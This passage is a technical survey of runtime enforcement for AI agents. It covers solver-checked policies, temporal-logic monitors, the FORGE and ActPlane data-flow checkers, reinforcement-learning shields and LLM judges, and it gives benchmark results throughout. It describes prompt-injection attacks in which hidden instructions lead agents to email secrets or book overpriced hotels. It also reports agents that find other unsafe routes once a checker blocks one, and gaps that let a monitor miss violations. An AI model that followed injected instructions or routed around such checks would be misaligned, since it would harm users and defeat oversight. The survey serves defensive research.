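Some rules are unnecessary for every request, so a company can delete them once instead of skipping them each time. Cedar's analysis tools can identify such rules with a solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. To test a rule, the insurer would use the solver to search for a request whose verdict changes when the rule is removed. If no such request exists, the insurer can delete the rule. It should test one rule at a time and delete each redundant rule before testing the next, because two identical prohibitions are each redundant but deleting both would cause missed violations.

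In the example applications, Cutler and colleagues' comparison of whole policy sets before and after a rewrite took 75 milliseconds on average. That is too slow to run on every action but acceptable before deployment. Larger sets would presumably take longer. The method also depends on the policy language being restricted. No algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so a company that uses full Datalog can't rely on such a test.

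A finding that a rule is redundant can become outdated even if nobody changes the policies. Cutler and colleagues replaced a policy that covered a group of actions with separate policies for each action, and the solver confirmed that the verdicts stayed the same. When they added a new action that counted as part of one of the old ones, the two versions no longer agreed. A redundant rule may thus become necessary when the application changes, and if that rule is a prohibition, skipping it will cause violations to be missed.

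Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a solver to find gaps and conflicts in rules for AI agents. ActGov describes each tool call by a fixed set of records with a limited number of possible values. One record states whether the tool sends data outside, for example, and another whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source. A language model drafts the rules. The solver then looks for a combination of records *r* and a verdict *v* such that

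$$\text{Domain}(r) \wedge P(r, v) \wedge \neg A(r, v)$$

Here Domain(*r*) means that the combination is possible, *P*(*r*, *v*) means that the rules give the verdict *v*, and *A*(*r*, *v*) means that the result meets a safety requirement.

The insurer might require that the agent never send data to an address from an untrusted web page. If the draft rules allow emails to any known customer regardless of where the address came from, the solver will find a case in which the customer is known, the address is untrusted and the verdict is "allow". The language model then revises the rules, and the process repeats until the solver finds no more violations. This search may take exponential time in the worst case, but it doesn't delay any action, because at run time ActGov only fills in the records and applies the finished rules.

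Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model, the share of successful attacks fell from 8.6 to 0.7 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 77 to 60 per cent. With rules developed for a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10 per cent of ordinary tasks. Solver checks of this kind can rule out specified violations, but they don't prevent the rules from being far too restrictive.

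The solver's guarantee covers only the records. A language model fills in some of them, and if it labels an untrusted address as the user's own, the email will pass the verified rules. Other records come directly from the system, including one that shows whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. That record is correct only if ActGov has tracked the agent's earlier actions.

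## How can a checker apply rules about what has already happened?

Whether an action complies with a rule can depend on what happened before it. A coding agent may commit its changes only if the tests have passed since its last edit. The insurer's agent may email an outside address only if the text doesn't derive from a secret file. The same commit or email may therefore comply at one time but not another, and the checker can't tell which by inspecting the action alone.

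A checker can log everything the agent does and search the log before each action. In a session of 10,000 actions, rereading the whole log every time would take about 50 million steps. A monitor avoids this by keeping a summary of the past and updating it after each event. If the summary contains everything needed to check the rule, the monitor never has to reread the log.

### One bit of history

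For the rule about tests, the summary only needs to record whether the tests have passed since the last edit. The monitor can be a state machine with two states, "untested" and "tested". It starts in "untested". A passing test run moves it to "tested", an edit moves it back, and every other event leaves the state unchanged. The checker allows a commit only when the monitor is in the "tested" state.

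| Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits a file | Untested | |
| The tests fail | Untested | |
| The agent edits the file again | Untested | |
| The tests pass | Tested | |
| The agent tries to commit | Tested | Allow |
| The agent edits another file | Untested | |
| The agent tries to commit | Untested | Block |

Past-time temporal logic expresses such rules with operators like "previously" and "since". Here the condition for committing is "no edit since a pass". If *s<sub>t</sub>* is true when the state after event *t* is "tested", the update is

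$$s_t = \text{pass}_t \lor (\neg\,\text{edit}_t \land s_{t-1})$$

The checker sets the state to "tested" if the tests have just passed, or if the state was already "tested" and the latest event isn't an edit. This update takes the same amount of time however many events came before it.

The machine is slightly too lenient if the agent can edit files while the tests are running. If the agent edits a file during a run and the tests then pass, the machine ends in "tested" even though the tests may have run on the old code. Adding a third state, "testing", fixes this. The start of a test run moves the machine to "testing", an edit moves it back to "untested", and a pass moves it to "tested" only if it is still in "testing".

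### What a monitor costs

*Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (Demir and Ulus, 2026) builds monitors for past-time rules by splitting each rule into parts and updating every part once per event. A part without a time limit needs a fixed amount of storage. A part with a limit, such as "a supervisor approved this within the last 100 steps", needs a record of when approvals happened. In the worst case, the number of separate periods stored is proportional to the limit. Memory therefore depends on the rules and their time limits, but not on the length of the session.

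The tool LoomRV merges identical parts of different rules, much as Rete shares joins. It checked 30 rules against a million events in 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, which is less than a microsecond per event for all 30. With a separate monitor for each rule, the same software took 1.6 to 4.4 seconds. Even when ten rules had little in common, the combined monitor was up to 3.2 times as fast as separate monitors, mainly because it read the log once instead of ten times.

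The monitor's state grows when a rule refers to many objects. To enforce "Send a file only after a supervisor has approved it", the monitor must record whether each file has been approved. For a million files, that takes a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. If each approval covers one file and one of 10,000 recipients, there are 10 billion possible pairs, but the monitor only has to store the approved ones. If approvals expire after 30 days, it can also delete the old ones.

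A larger state doesn't have to slow each check if the monitor can look up the right entry directly. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports about 1.4 microseconds for checks that needed only a table lookup, and longer times for those that had to compute a shortest path. These times exclude the language model and the network.

Rules about the future, such as "after a complaint, do not close the case until a supervisor has replied", can require far larger monitors. The usual construction turns such a rule into an automaton whose states represent different requirements for the rest of the session. The number of states can be exponential in the length of the rule. One event may also lead to several possible next states, so the monitor must track sets of states, which adds a second exponential. *A Note on Runtime Verification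 of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes this doubly exponential growth for linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic for such rules. According to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018), the bound is tight, so no construction can avoid that growth for every rule.

Five yes-or-no demands have 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations, and those 32 states have 2<sup>32</sup> subsets, more than 4 billion. This growth affects the construction of the monitor before deployment. Once the table exists, each event takes only one lookup, as in EMICRO. A past-time rule with 32 parts may also have 4 billion possible states, but the monitor stores only the current 32 bits and computes the next ones without listing the other states.

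A rule is therefore easier to check when it is written as a condition on the action the agent is about to take. The rule about complaints can become "close a case only if a supervisor has replied since the last complaint", which blocks the same closures and needs only a past-time monitor.

Some rules can't be monitored at all. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors that report "true", "false" or "undecided". If a rule requires the agent to keep repeating its file audits forever, the verdict stays "undecided", because after any finite history the agent could still keep the rule or break it. If the rule requires an audit every week, the checker can detect a violation but can't prevent it by blocking an action. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies temporal logic to European data-protection law, distinguishes events that an enforcer can suppress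 from events that it can cause. To guarantee a weekly audit, the insurer's checker would have to be able to start one.

### Tracing data through a session

The rule about the secret file depends on where data went as well as on the order of events. One agent may read the file and summarise it for a second agent, which then writes the email. FORGE, called PCAS in the first version of its paper, records such connections in an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and edges connect it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. If two agents work in parallel without exchanging anything, a secret that one reads doesn't restrict the other.

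FORGE's policies use recursive Datalog rules to follow these connections. A simplified policy for the insurer is:

```
HasSecret(e)  :-  SecretFile(e).
HasSecret(e)  :-  DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)       :-  ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The first rule labels the event that returns the secret file. The second labels every event that depends on a labelled one, so the label reaches the summary, then the message to the second agent, then the email. The third blocks the email if it is going outside the company.

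The graph can also express rules about order. In a case study with the coding assistant VS Code Copilot Chat, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until every edit had been followed by a passing security scan. A scan counted only if it depended on the edit, so the agent couldn't scan first and edit afterwards. When the agent wrote a database query that attackers could exploit, FORGE stopped it from publishing. The agent then ran the scan, which found the flaw. It had to fix the query and pass a second scan before it could publish.

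These checks are correct only if the graph is up to date. FORGE runs several copies of its policy engine, each with its own copy of the graph, and numbers the updates to the graph. Each request for a verdict includes the number of the update that completes the action's history, and the engine waits until its copy has reached that number. Without the wait, the engine could wrongly allow an email because the record of the file being read arrived a millisecond late. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* acknowledges that if a single function in the agent's software starts several tasks at once, FORGE may still check an action before it has recorded all of those tasks' messages.

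The graph only grows during a session, and FORGE doesn't yet reuse its earlier conclusions as Rete does. A language model's reply depends on every message in its history, and if 1,000 messages each depend on all the earlier ones, the graph has about 500,000 edges. Datalog's polynomial bound keeps this manageable, but the time per check isn't constant, unlike the test monitor's. Incremental evaluation could help in long sessions, although it adds its own overhead.

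### Overhead and task success

In simulated airline customer service with 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision time was 0.19 milliseconds measured at the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Across the airline and retail tests, the median run time of a task rose by less than 7 per cent and the average price of the model calls by less than 4 per cent.

Run time rose by 35 to 104 per cent in the information-flow tests, where a document contained hidden instructions to email top-secret plans to an attacker. Part of the increase came from extra calls to the language model, since an agent blocked by FORGE receives an explanation and tries something else. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to FORGE, because the unprotected agent sent the plans to the attacker in all five trials.

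Agents could generally still finish their customer-service tasks when FORGE blocked some of their actions. The overall success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for the retailer. The airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one action, where success rose from 38.6 to 69.7 per cent. In the other airline tasks, it stayed at 84.8 per cent. Its explanations probably helped, because an agent that learns why a cancellation isn't allowed can still change its approach.

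*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a less encouraging result on a related benchmark. A checker blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This single study needs replication, but it shows why a high blocking rate is a poor measure of success. FORGE's gains may depend on rules that also cover the alternative routes.

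### Labels in the operating system

FORGE records only what passes through the software functions it is connected to. If an agent writes a script that commits code, a checker at the level of tool calls may receive only the instruction to run the script. Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, instead monitors processes, files and network connections from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

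ActPlane stores labels instead of a graph. Every process, file and network endpoint has a 64-bit number in which each bit stands for one label, such as "influenced by the secret file". A process that reads a file gains the file's labels, and a file gains the labels of any process that writes to it. Suppose a program with the label 0100 reads a file with the secret label 0001. The program's labels become 0100 OR 0001 = 0101, and a rule about the secret label then blocks it from connecting to an outside address. The check uses only the current labels, regardless of how many steps the data has taken.

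For rules about order, ActPlane keeps a condition much like the state machine for tests. It can hold up to 128 rules at once, which is enough for any of the coding projects whose instruction files Zheng and colleagues studied, but not for an insurer with thousands of separate client rules.

The extra time varies a lot between operations. These are median times in microseconds:

| Operation | Without ActPlane | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
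|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 0.58 | 1.24 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
| Write to a file | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Open a network connection | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.98 | 3.17 |
| Start a program | 248.30 | 263.95 | 314.86 | 317.03 |

Opening a file slows down the most in relative terms because ActPlane looks up the file's path and scans the rules. With 100 rules, a tool call that opens 10,000 files would take about 0.13 seconds longer, which is small compared with the 2 to 10 seconds that Zheng and colleagues give for one language model turn.

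With 32 rules, ActPlane made a replayed agent session take 1.9 per cent longer and compiling the Linux kernel take 6.5 per cent longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4 per cent. None of these runs triggered a rule, so the figures exclude the time an agent needs to recover from a block, which mattered in FORGE's information-flow tests.

Monitoring the operating system also caught more violations. In 114 test sessions that contained a violation, ActPlane detected 77 per cent, compared with 34 to 40 per cent for three checkers that monitored tool calls. A language model had translated the written policies into ActPlane's rules, and some were too narrow. After the model revised the rules once for the missed cases, detection rose to 95 per cent.

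### Labels that never come off

The monitor for the test rule can return to an earlier state because passing the tests again makes the previous edits irrelevant, but nothing an agent does later undoes its reading of a secret file. ActPlane therefore never removes a label by default, and an event in FORGE's graph stays connected to everything that may have influenced it. This prevents missed violations, but the labels also spread to data that contains no secret.

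Suppose the insurer's agent reads a secret medical file to answer an internal question, and a customer later asks for the office's opening hours. The file is still in the language model's context, and the agent's reply may depend on anything there, so the reply gets the secret label and the checker blocks it. The agent may soon be unable to email anyone outside the company. This is called over-tainting, or label creep.

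Experiments with FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with hidden malicious instructions, show how much this can matter. The labels mark untrusted text instead of secrets but spread in the same way. One policy, taken from a system called FIDES, labels the agent's whole context, so the agent can't take any action with consequences after reading untrusted text. The other policy checks the individual arguments of an action, so it can still allow an email after the agent has read an untrusted page, if the address came from the user's request.

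| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 83.7% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| Labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| Checks on each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

In all three cases, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Checking individual arguments recovered more than half of the lost tasks with almost the same protection. But this method requires suitable rules for every kind of action, and one set of rules was incomplete. It had no rule comparing a hotel booking with the user's limits on price and rating, so in a few runs without the repeated request, an attacker got the agent to book the most expensive hotel.

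Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an action and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way for one agent, with misses in 3.9 per cent of episodes. None of the 34 attack calls in the test got through, but the method no longer guarantees that a label always follows the data.

A better arrangement of agents and tools also reduces the spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) varied the size and structure of simulated agent systems and found that both strongly affected how far labels spread. No design prevented the problem entirely, so a person or program has to remove labels deliberately, which is called declassification. In ActPlane, whoever wrote a rule can clear its labels, but an agent can't clear labels that a higher authority imposed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*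 (2026) suggests asking a person to authorise such decisions. An employee could confirm that the email contains only opening hours, but that would take seconds or minutes instead of microseconds.

The insurer can avoid many of these requests by starting a fresh process with an empty context for each customer's case. Zheng and colleagues recommend a new subprocess as a practical way to clear accumulated labels. The new process must not receive anything derived from the old one's secrets. If the agent passes it a summary of the medical file without the file's label, the checker will let the summary out.

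## What does it cost to block actions that make a later violation unavoidable?

A monitor can stop an action that breaks a rule now, but not a compliant action that makes a later violation certain, such as opening the fraud investigation on day 25, five days before the customer's file was due. A shield blocks such actions by looking ahead in a model of the environment. A designer can compute which actions to block in advance and store the results, so each check is only a table lookup. Filling the table takes most of the computation, because the number of situations it has to cover multiplies with each added fact or rule.

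*Shield Synthesis* (2015) proposed shields for systems that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017; conference version 2018). Such agents may break a rule just by trying something new. Most later work on shielded learning builds on this paper.

The method needs a finite model of how the environment can respond to each action, and a set of bad states, in which a rule is broken. It works backward from the bad states to find all the safe states, from which the agent can avoid the bad ones forever. The shield then allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to a safe state. It can use the same computation either to give the agent a list of allowed actions before the agent chooses or to replace a forbidden action afterwards.

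One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. If nothing flows out in that time, the tank can gain up to 6 litres. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

### A map with a dead end

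Suppose a delivery robot moves around this map:

```
left room  <--  junction  -->  right room
                   ^
                   |
                 start    -->  yard
```

The robot can stay in the yard or in either room indefinitely, but at the junction it can't wait or turn back. One rule forbids entering the left room, and another forbids entering the right.

Let *W*<sub>0</sub> be the set of states that break no rule. The backward computation repeats the step

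$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action at } s \text{ has all its possible outcomes in } W_i \,\}$$

until the set stops changing. Here *W*<sub>0</sub> contains the start, the junction and the yard. Both moves from the junction lead to a forbidden room, so *W*<sub>1</sub> contains only the start and the yard. The start stays in the set because the robot can go to the yard, and nothing changes after that. The shield allows only the move to the yard.

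The formula covers all possible outcomes because the robot may not control which one occurs. If a guard sometimes opened a way back from the junction, the junction would still be removed from the set, since the guard might not come.

Now suppose that two teams each build a shield for one of the rules:

| Shield for | States it treats as safe | Moves allowed at the start | Moves allowed at the junction |
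|---|---|---|---|
| The left-room rule | Start, junction, right room, yard | Junction, yard | Right |
| The right-room rule | Start, junction, left room, yard | Junction, yard | Left |
| Both rules together | Start, yard | Yard | None |

Each separate shield lets the robot enter the junction because the robot can still obey that shield's own rule afterward. Once the robot is there, the two shields have no allowed move in common. Separate shields for the insurer's two rules, the deadline and the ban on releasing files during an investigation, would fail in the same way, because both would let the agent open the investigation on day 25.

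*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls two sets of allowed actions compatible if they share at least one action in every state. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) show that separately computed shields can be combined if the rules are such that, whenever the agent can still satisfy each rule on its own, it can also still satisfy all of them together. Entering the junction breaks this condition.

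A designer could repair the two shields by marking the junction as bad, because the shields allow no common move there, and then working backward again. This produces the correct joint shield, but it requires searching the rules' joint graph, which separate shields were meant to avoid.

### Sixty trillion states

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) gives the time for the backward computation as O(*m* + *n*), which is linear in the size of the state graph. The algorithm can count the actions still available in each state. When it marks a state as bad, it crosses out every action that might lead there, and it marks any state whose count reaches zero. It therefore handles each transition only once.

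But the graph can be enormous. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no features has 2<sup>30</sup> states, about a billion. If each state has ten actions with one outcome each, and each transition takes a microsecond, the computation takes about three hours. A table with one bit per action fills 1.3 gigabytes.

Rules that depend on history increase the cost, because the shield also has to track how far each rule has progressed. Ten rules, each with a three-state monitor, have up to 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 combinations, which gives the joint graph up to 63 trillion states. At that size, under the same assumptions, the computation would take 20 years and the table would fill 79 terabytes. Many of these combinations may be impossible, so the real graph could be much smaller.

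Running the ten monitors takes ten small updates per event, but the shield has to cover every combination of monitor states that might occur later. Adding an eleventh rule of the same kind adds one update per event for the monitors but can triple the size of the shield's graph.

After the computation, each check takes little time. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested a standard shield on a simulated drone delivery task with about 87,000 states. Preparing the shield took less than a second, and it then handled about 2,200 decisions per second, including the time to simulate the drone. The insurer would have to repeat the preparation whenever it changed a rule, though, so an exact shield suits rules that rarely change.

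An agent trained with a shield also still needs it after learning its task. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. When tested without a shield, an agent trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games, while an agent trained with one won only 698 because it had never been allowed to crash and so hadn't learned to avoid crashing. When tested with a shield, they won 913 and 906 games respectively.

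### Leaving features out

The simplest way to shrink the graph is to model only what matters for the rules. If the insurer can describe the relevant situation with 12 features instead of 30, the joint graph shrinks to at most 242 million states, and the computation takes 40 minutes instead of 20 years. Alshiekh and colleagues did this for a simulated car on a course of 480 by 480 pixels. Their shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and the shield took two seconds to compute.

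Leaving a relevant feature out of the model causes errors. Suppose the insurer's model doesn't record whether a customer has consented. If the model allows that the customer may not have consented, the shield will block permitted emails. If it assumes consent, the shield will miss violations. Alshiekh and colleagues require the cautious version, in which the simplified model includes everything the real environment can do.

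Finding the right simplification takes skilled work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) say the effort of building a model is one of the main barriers to using shields. Their software generates the model automatically for a family of grid games, whose program code already defines what each move can do. An insurance business has no such code. The software also lists every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

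Designers can save time by accepting a shield that blocks every unsafe action but also some safe ones. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) notes that, for efficiency, designers usually don't compute the most permissive shield.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Most of the states in a complete table never occur. Online shielding saves work by examining only the states the agent could reach soon. In the Snake game, the agent's snake can choose its direction only at crossings. While that snake travels along a corridor, Könighofer and colleagues' shield builds a small model of the next crossing, including everywhere the other snake might be by then. For each direction, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps.

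Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these computations for each setting. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and at close to 30 the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest took minutes. For comparison, they cite an earlier offline shield for a similar game that looked ten steps ahead and took about six hours to compute.

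A 15-step shield was enough to prevent every collision during one agent's training. In a test of 100 games, that agent won 96 with the shield in place, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

However, a short look-ahead can miss a trap. From the robot's starting point, looking one move ahead reveals no violation, since the junction is allowed. On day 25, the insurer's shield would have to look at least five days ahead, because no rule is broken until the deadline on day 30. A shield that looked only three days ahead would let the agent open the investigation. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach a state where every available action is risky, and recommend looking further ahead than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points. That distance is easy to measure in a maze, but an insurer's deadlines may lie hundreds of actions away.

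The method also has no upper limit on the time one computation may take, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can wait for the result.

### Splitting the problem into parts

An agent often can't observe everything that matters. The insurer's agent may not know whether a colleague has just opened an investigation, so its shield has to allow for the whole set of states the world might be in. With *n* possible states there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 such sets, so even 20 states produce about a million.

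*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces this number by dividing the model. A large maze might be split into four quadrants, each with its own shield. Each quadrant's model includes the squares just beyond its border but not what happens after the agent reaches them. The agent may take only actions that all the relevant shields allow.

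| Task | Time for one shield | Time for the split version |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze (37 states) | 1 s | 2 s |
| Medium maze (101 states) | 598 s | 55 s |
| Large maze (257 states) | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Escaping a faster robot (10,368 states) | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercepting a robot (49,235 states) | Timed out | 4,601 s |

Splitting doesn't help with the smallest maze, but it makes the medium one about 11 times faster and the last task possible at all.

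Carr and colleagues prove that no action allowed by all the shields leads into a forbidden state, but not that such an action always exists. For rules that only forbid places, their definitions seem to permit the trap on the robot's map. If the start and the junction were in different parts, the first part's model would end at the junction, so its shield would let the robot enter the junction, where it would have no allowed move. Their method for tasks with a goal would avoid this trap if the yard were the goal, because the first part's shield would require a path to the yard.

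Splitting is safer when the designer puts rules that could conflict in the same group. Suppose the ten rules from the earlier example fall into two groups of five, and no action can create a conflict between the groups. Each group has 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations of monitor states, so the two graphs together are about 120 times smaller than the joint graph. Someone has to show that the groups are independent, and deadlines and bans that concern the same file probably aren't.

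### Allowing a small risk

The strict shields described at the start block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If every email has a tiny chance of reaching the wrong person, such a shield may allow no emails at all. Many designers set a limit on risk instead.

At each decision, a shield usually compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one available and uses a threshold to block actions that are too much riskier. Könighofer and colleagues also use this approach. Heck and colleagues show that it doesn't limit the total risk. In their example, an agent goes through three stages. At each of the first two, it can choose between a harmless action and one that adds a 10 per cent chance of a violation. The last stage has an unavoidable 10 per cent chance.

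Taking one of the optional risks makes the total 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 19 per cent, and taking both makes it 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 27.1 per cent. A shield that allows up to twice the minimum risk will approve both, since it compares 19 per cent with 10 per cent each time. If the limit on the total is 20 per cent, the agent may take only one of these risks, so at the second stage the shield needs a record of whether the agent took the first.

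The errors can be much larger. In a simulated power-management task with a 1 per cent limit on the chance of reaching a bad state, one threshold shield allowed everything a greedy agent did, and the agent's chance was 47.9 per cent.

Even a shield that remembers the past cannot always both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with agents that would have stayed within it anyway. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can do both.

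In an insurance version of the proof, an agent receives a request that is equally likely to come from a customer or a broker. The agent can answer safely or in a way that is certain to leak data, and the overall chance of a leak must not exceed 50 per cent.

| Answer to a customer | Answer to a broker | Chance of a leak | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | Yes |
| Leaky | Safe | 50% | Yes |
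| Safe | Leaky | 50% | Yes |
| Leaky | Leaky | 100% | No |

Suppose a customer writes and the agent proposes the leaky answer. The shield must allow it, because the agent might give brokers the safe answer, which would keep it within the limit. By the same reasoning, the shield must allow a leaky answer to a broker. It therefore allows an agent that leaks in both cases and exceeds the limit. If it blocks either answer to stop that agent, it also interferes with an agent that stays within the limit.

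The conflict arises because the limit covers everything the agent might do, while the shield only receives what actually happened. It disappears when the limit is zero, because a strict shield then meets both requirements. A checker that could read the agent's whole plan in advance could also tell the four agents apart, but if a neural network drives the agent, the checker would have to compute the network's answers to requests that never arrived.

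With a limit above zero, a designer must choose between the two requirements. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the cases that didn't happen. It never blocks a compliant agent, but it can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the opposite. It always keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it blocked as much as a strict shield.

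A better compromise is to decide in advance where to allow the risk, such as by allowing leaky answers to customers but never to brokers. Heck and colleagues build such shields from a log of an agent's past decisions. They add one decision at a time to the allowed set and keep it only if the total risk stays within the limit. A version that needs no log starts out strict and adds decisions between runs. It must not add them during a run, because it would then allow a leaky answer to whoever happened to write, which is the error in the proof.

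In a drone task with a limit of 20 per cent, a greedy agent had a 24 per cent risk without a shield. A strict shield allowed 20.7 per cent of its actions, and the shield built from a log allowed 65.6 per cent while keeping the risk at 20 per cent. These shields are slower because they solve a small optimisation problem at each decision:

| Environment | States | Strict shield | Built from a log | Extended between runs |
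|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 2,700 per second | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| Power management | 797 | 2,900 | 2,300 | 1,600 |
| Drone, small | 1,859 | 2,700 | 1,600 | 700 |
| Drone, large | About 87,000 | 2,200 | 1,800 | 900 |

The figures are decisions per second, including the simulation. Even the slowest setting takes about 1.4 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for most inline checks. The new shields used up to 432 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 for the strict shield, and in most cases needed around 40,000 construction steps to approach their best performance. A greater obstacle for the insurer is that the method requires the exact probability of every outcome.

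### Agents on the open web

An agent that books travel or answers emails on the web has no such model, because pages change, sellers raise prices, and other people make decisions the agent can't observe. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some approximate model is necessary whenever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise there is no way to tell which actions are permitted.

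The model can be learned. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) covers environments whose inner workings are unknown, and Heck and colleagues describe methods of this type as learning an approximate model while the agent trains. The shield then guarantees safety only in the learned model, which won't contain a trap that the agent's experience hasn't revealed.

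In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield allows every action once the environment does something the model excludes. This avoids restricting the agent needlessly when the model is right, and the shield's guarantee applies only in that case anyway. On the web, where unexpected events are common, a shield that stopped the agent and asked a person would be safer.

The opposite error is to be so cautious that the model includes every conceivable outcome. Suppose an agent has 1,000 euros to arrange a trip, and the rules forbid exceeding the budget or leaving the traveller without a room. A non-refundable flight costs 700 euros, and a suitable room now costs 280. If the model puts no upper limit on the price of the room, the agent can never safely buy the flight, because the price might rise above 300 euros a minute later.

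To shield this agent, a designer would need a short list of facts that the rules depend on, such as the money spent and the bookings the agent can still cancel. The designer would also need a reliable way to read these facts from web pages, and firm limits on how each action can change them. The agent would need a safe action that is always available. Doing nothing is often safe, but not when a rule sets a deadline.

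This is much less than a model of the whole web, and a backup plan can reduce it further. Könighofer and colleagues describe a related technique, model predictive shielding, in which the checker tests before each action whether one fixed, safe policy could still bring the system to safety within a set number of steps. The checker then has to follow only one plan instead of every possible future, but it blocks some actions that would have been safe under a different plan.

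For the trip, the agent could first reserve a refundable room, with cancellation as the backup plan, and then buy the flight, for a total of 980 euros. For the insurer on day 25, the checker would stop the agent from opening the investigation because no compliant plan could follow it. The agent could instead send the customer the file and open the investigation later that day.

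## What does it cost when a rule needs a language model's judgement?

A shield can work from a short list of facts, such as deadlines and bookings, but a rule like "do not give misleading advice" comes with no such list. Suppose a customer asks whether their home insurance covers flooding from a nearby river, and the agent replies, "Your policy covers water damage." The reply is true because the policy covers burst pipes, but this customer will probably conclude that it covers floods too. The same reply would be good advice if the customer had asked about a burst pipe.

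A checker can't tell whether a reply is misleading by looking up its sentences in a table, because the answer depends on the question, the policy and what a reader would infer. Banning the phrase "covers water damage" would block a good reply that uses it and allow a misleading one worded differently. The checker has to interpret the text, which in practice requires a language model or a classifier built from one.

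Language models can also match keywords without checking what a rule covers. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, found that this was a common error when they tested models on conversations paired with written policies. GPT-5.5, for example, could treat a chatbot as endorsing a claim that it had denied or had only attributed to someone else.

### Three ways to apply many rules

Suppose the insurer has 100 such rules, each 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and an email and the conversation before it total 2,000 tokens. The insurer could ask a model about one rule at a time, put all the rules in one prompt, or train a classifier to apply the rules without having them in its input.

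| Method | Calls per email | Tokens to read per email | To change a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per rule | 100 | 205,000 | Edit one prompt |
| Whole rulebook in one prompt | 1 | 7,000 | Edit the prompt |
| Rules trained into a classifier | 1 | 2,000 | Make new training data and retrain |

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens read, checking 100,000 emails a day would cost $20,500, $700 or $200. These figures ignore the text the model writes and any reuse of text it has already processed, so the gap between the first two can be much smaller. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that judging one criterion at a time multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost by a much smaller factor.

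If separate calls can run in parallel, the email waits for the slowest one. A single call takes longer as the rulebook grows, because the model has more to read and often more to reason about. In *PL-Guard* (2026), which combines a language model with logical rules, the running time grew less than proportionally as the policy became more detailed, but it still reached about 30 seconds per example with the recommended policy. That policy let through fewer unsafe answers than a minimal one (0.5 per cent, down from 2.0), and adding more detail brought no further improvement.

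### Accuracy with longer rulebooks

Most of the evidence on long rule lists comes from models following instructions while writing. Checking finished text is a different task, but it also requires the model to keep track of many rules at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 constraints each and checked the results with ordinary programs. With eight constraints, a model that met each one about 41 per cent of the time met all eight 5.7 per cent of the time. Even the strongest model met all its constraints less than half the time once it had seven.

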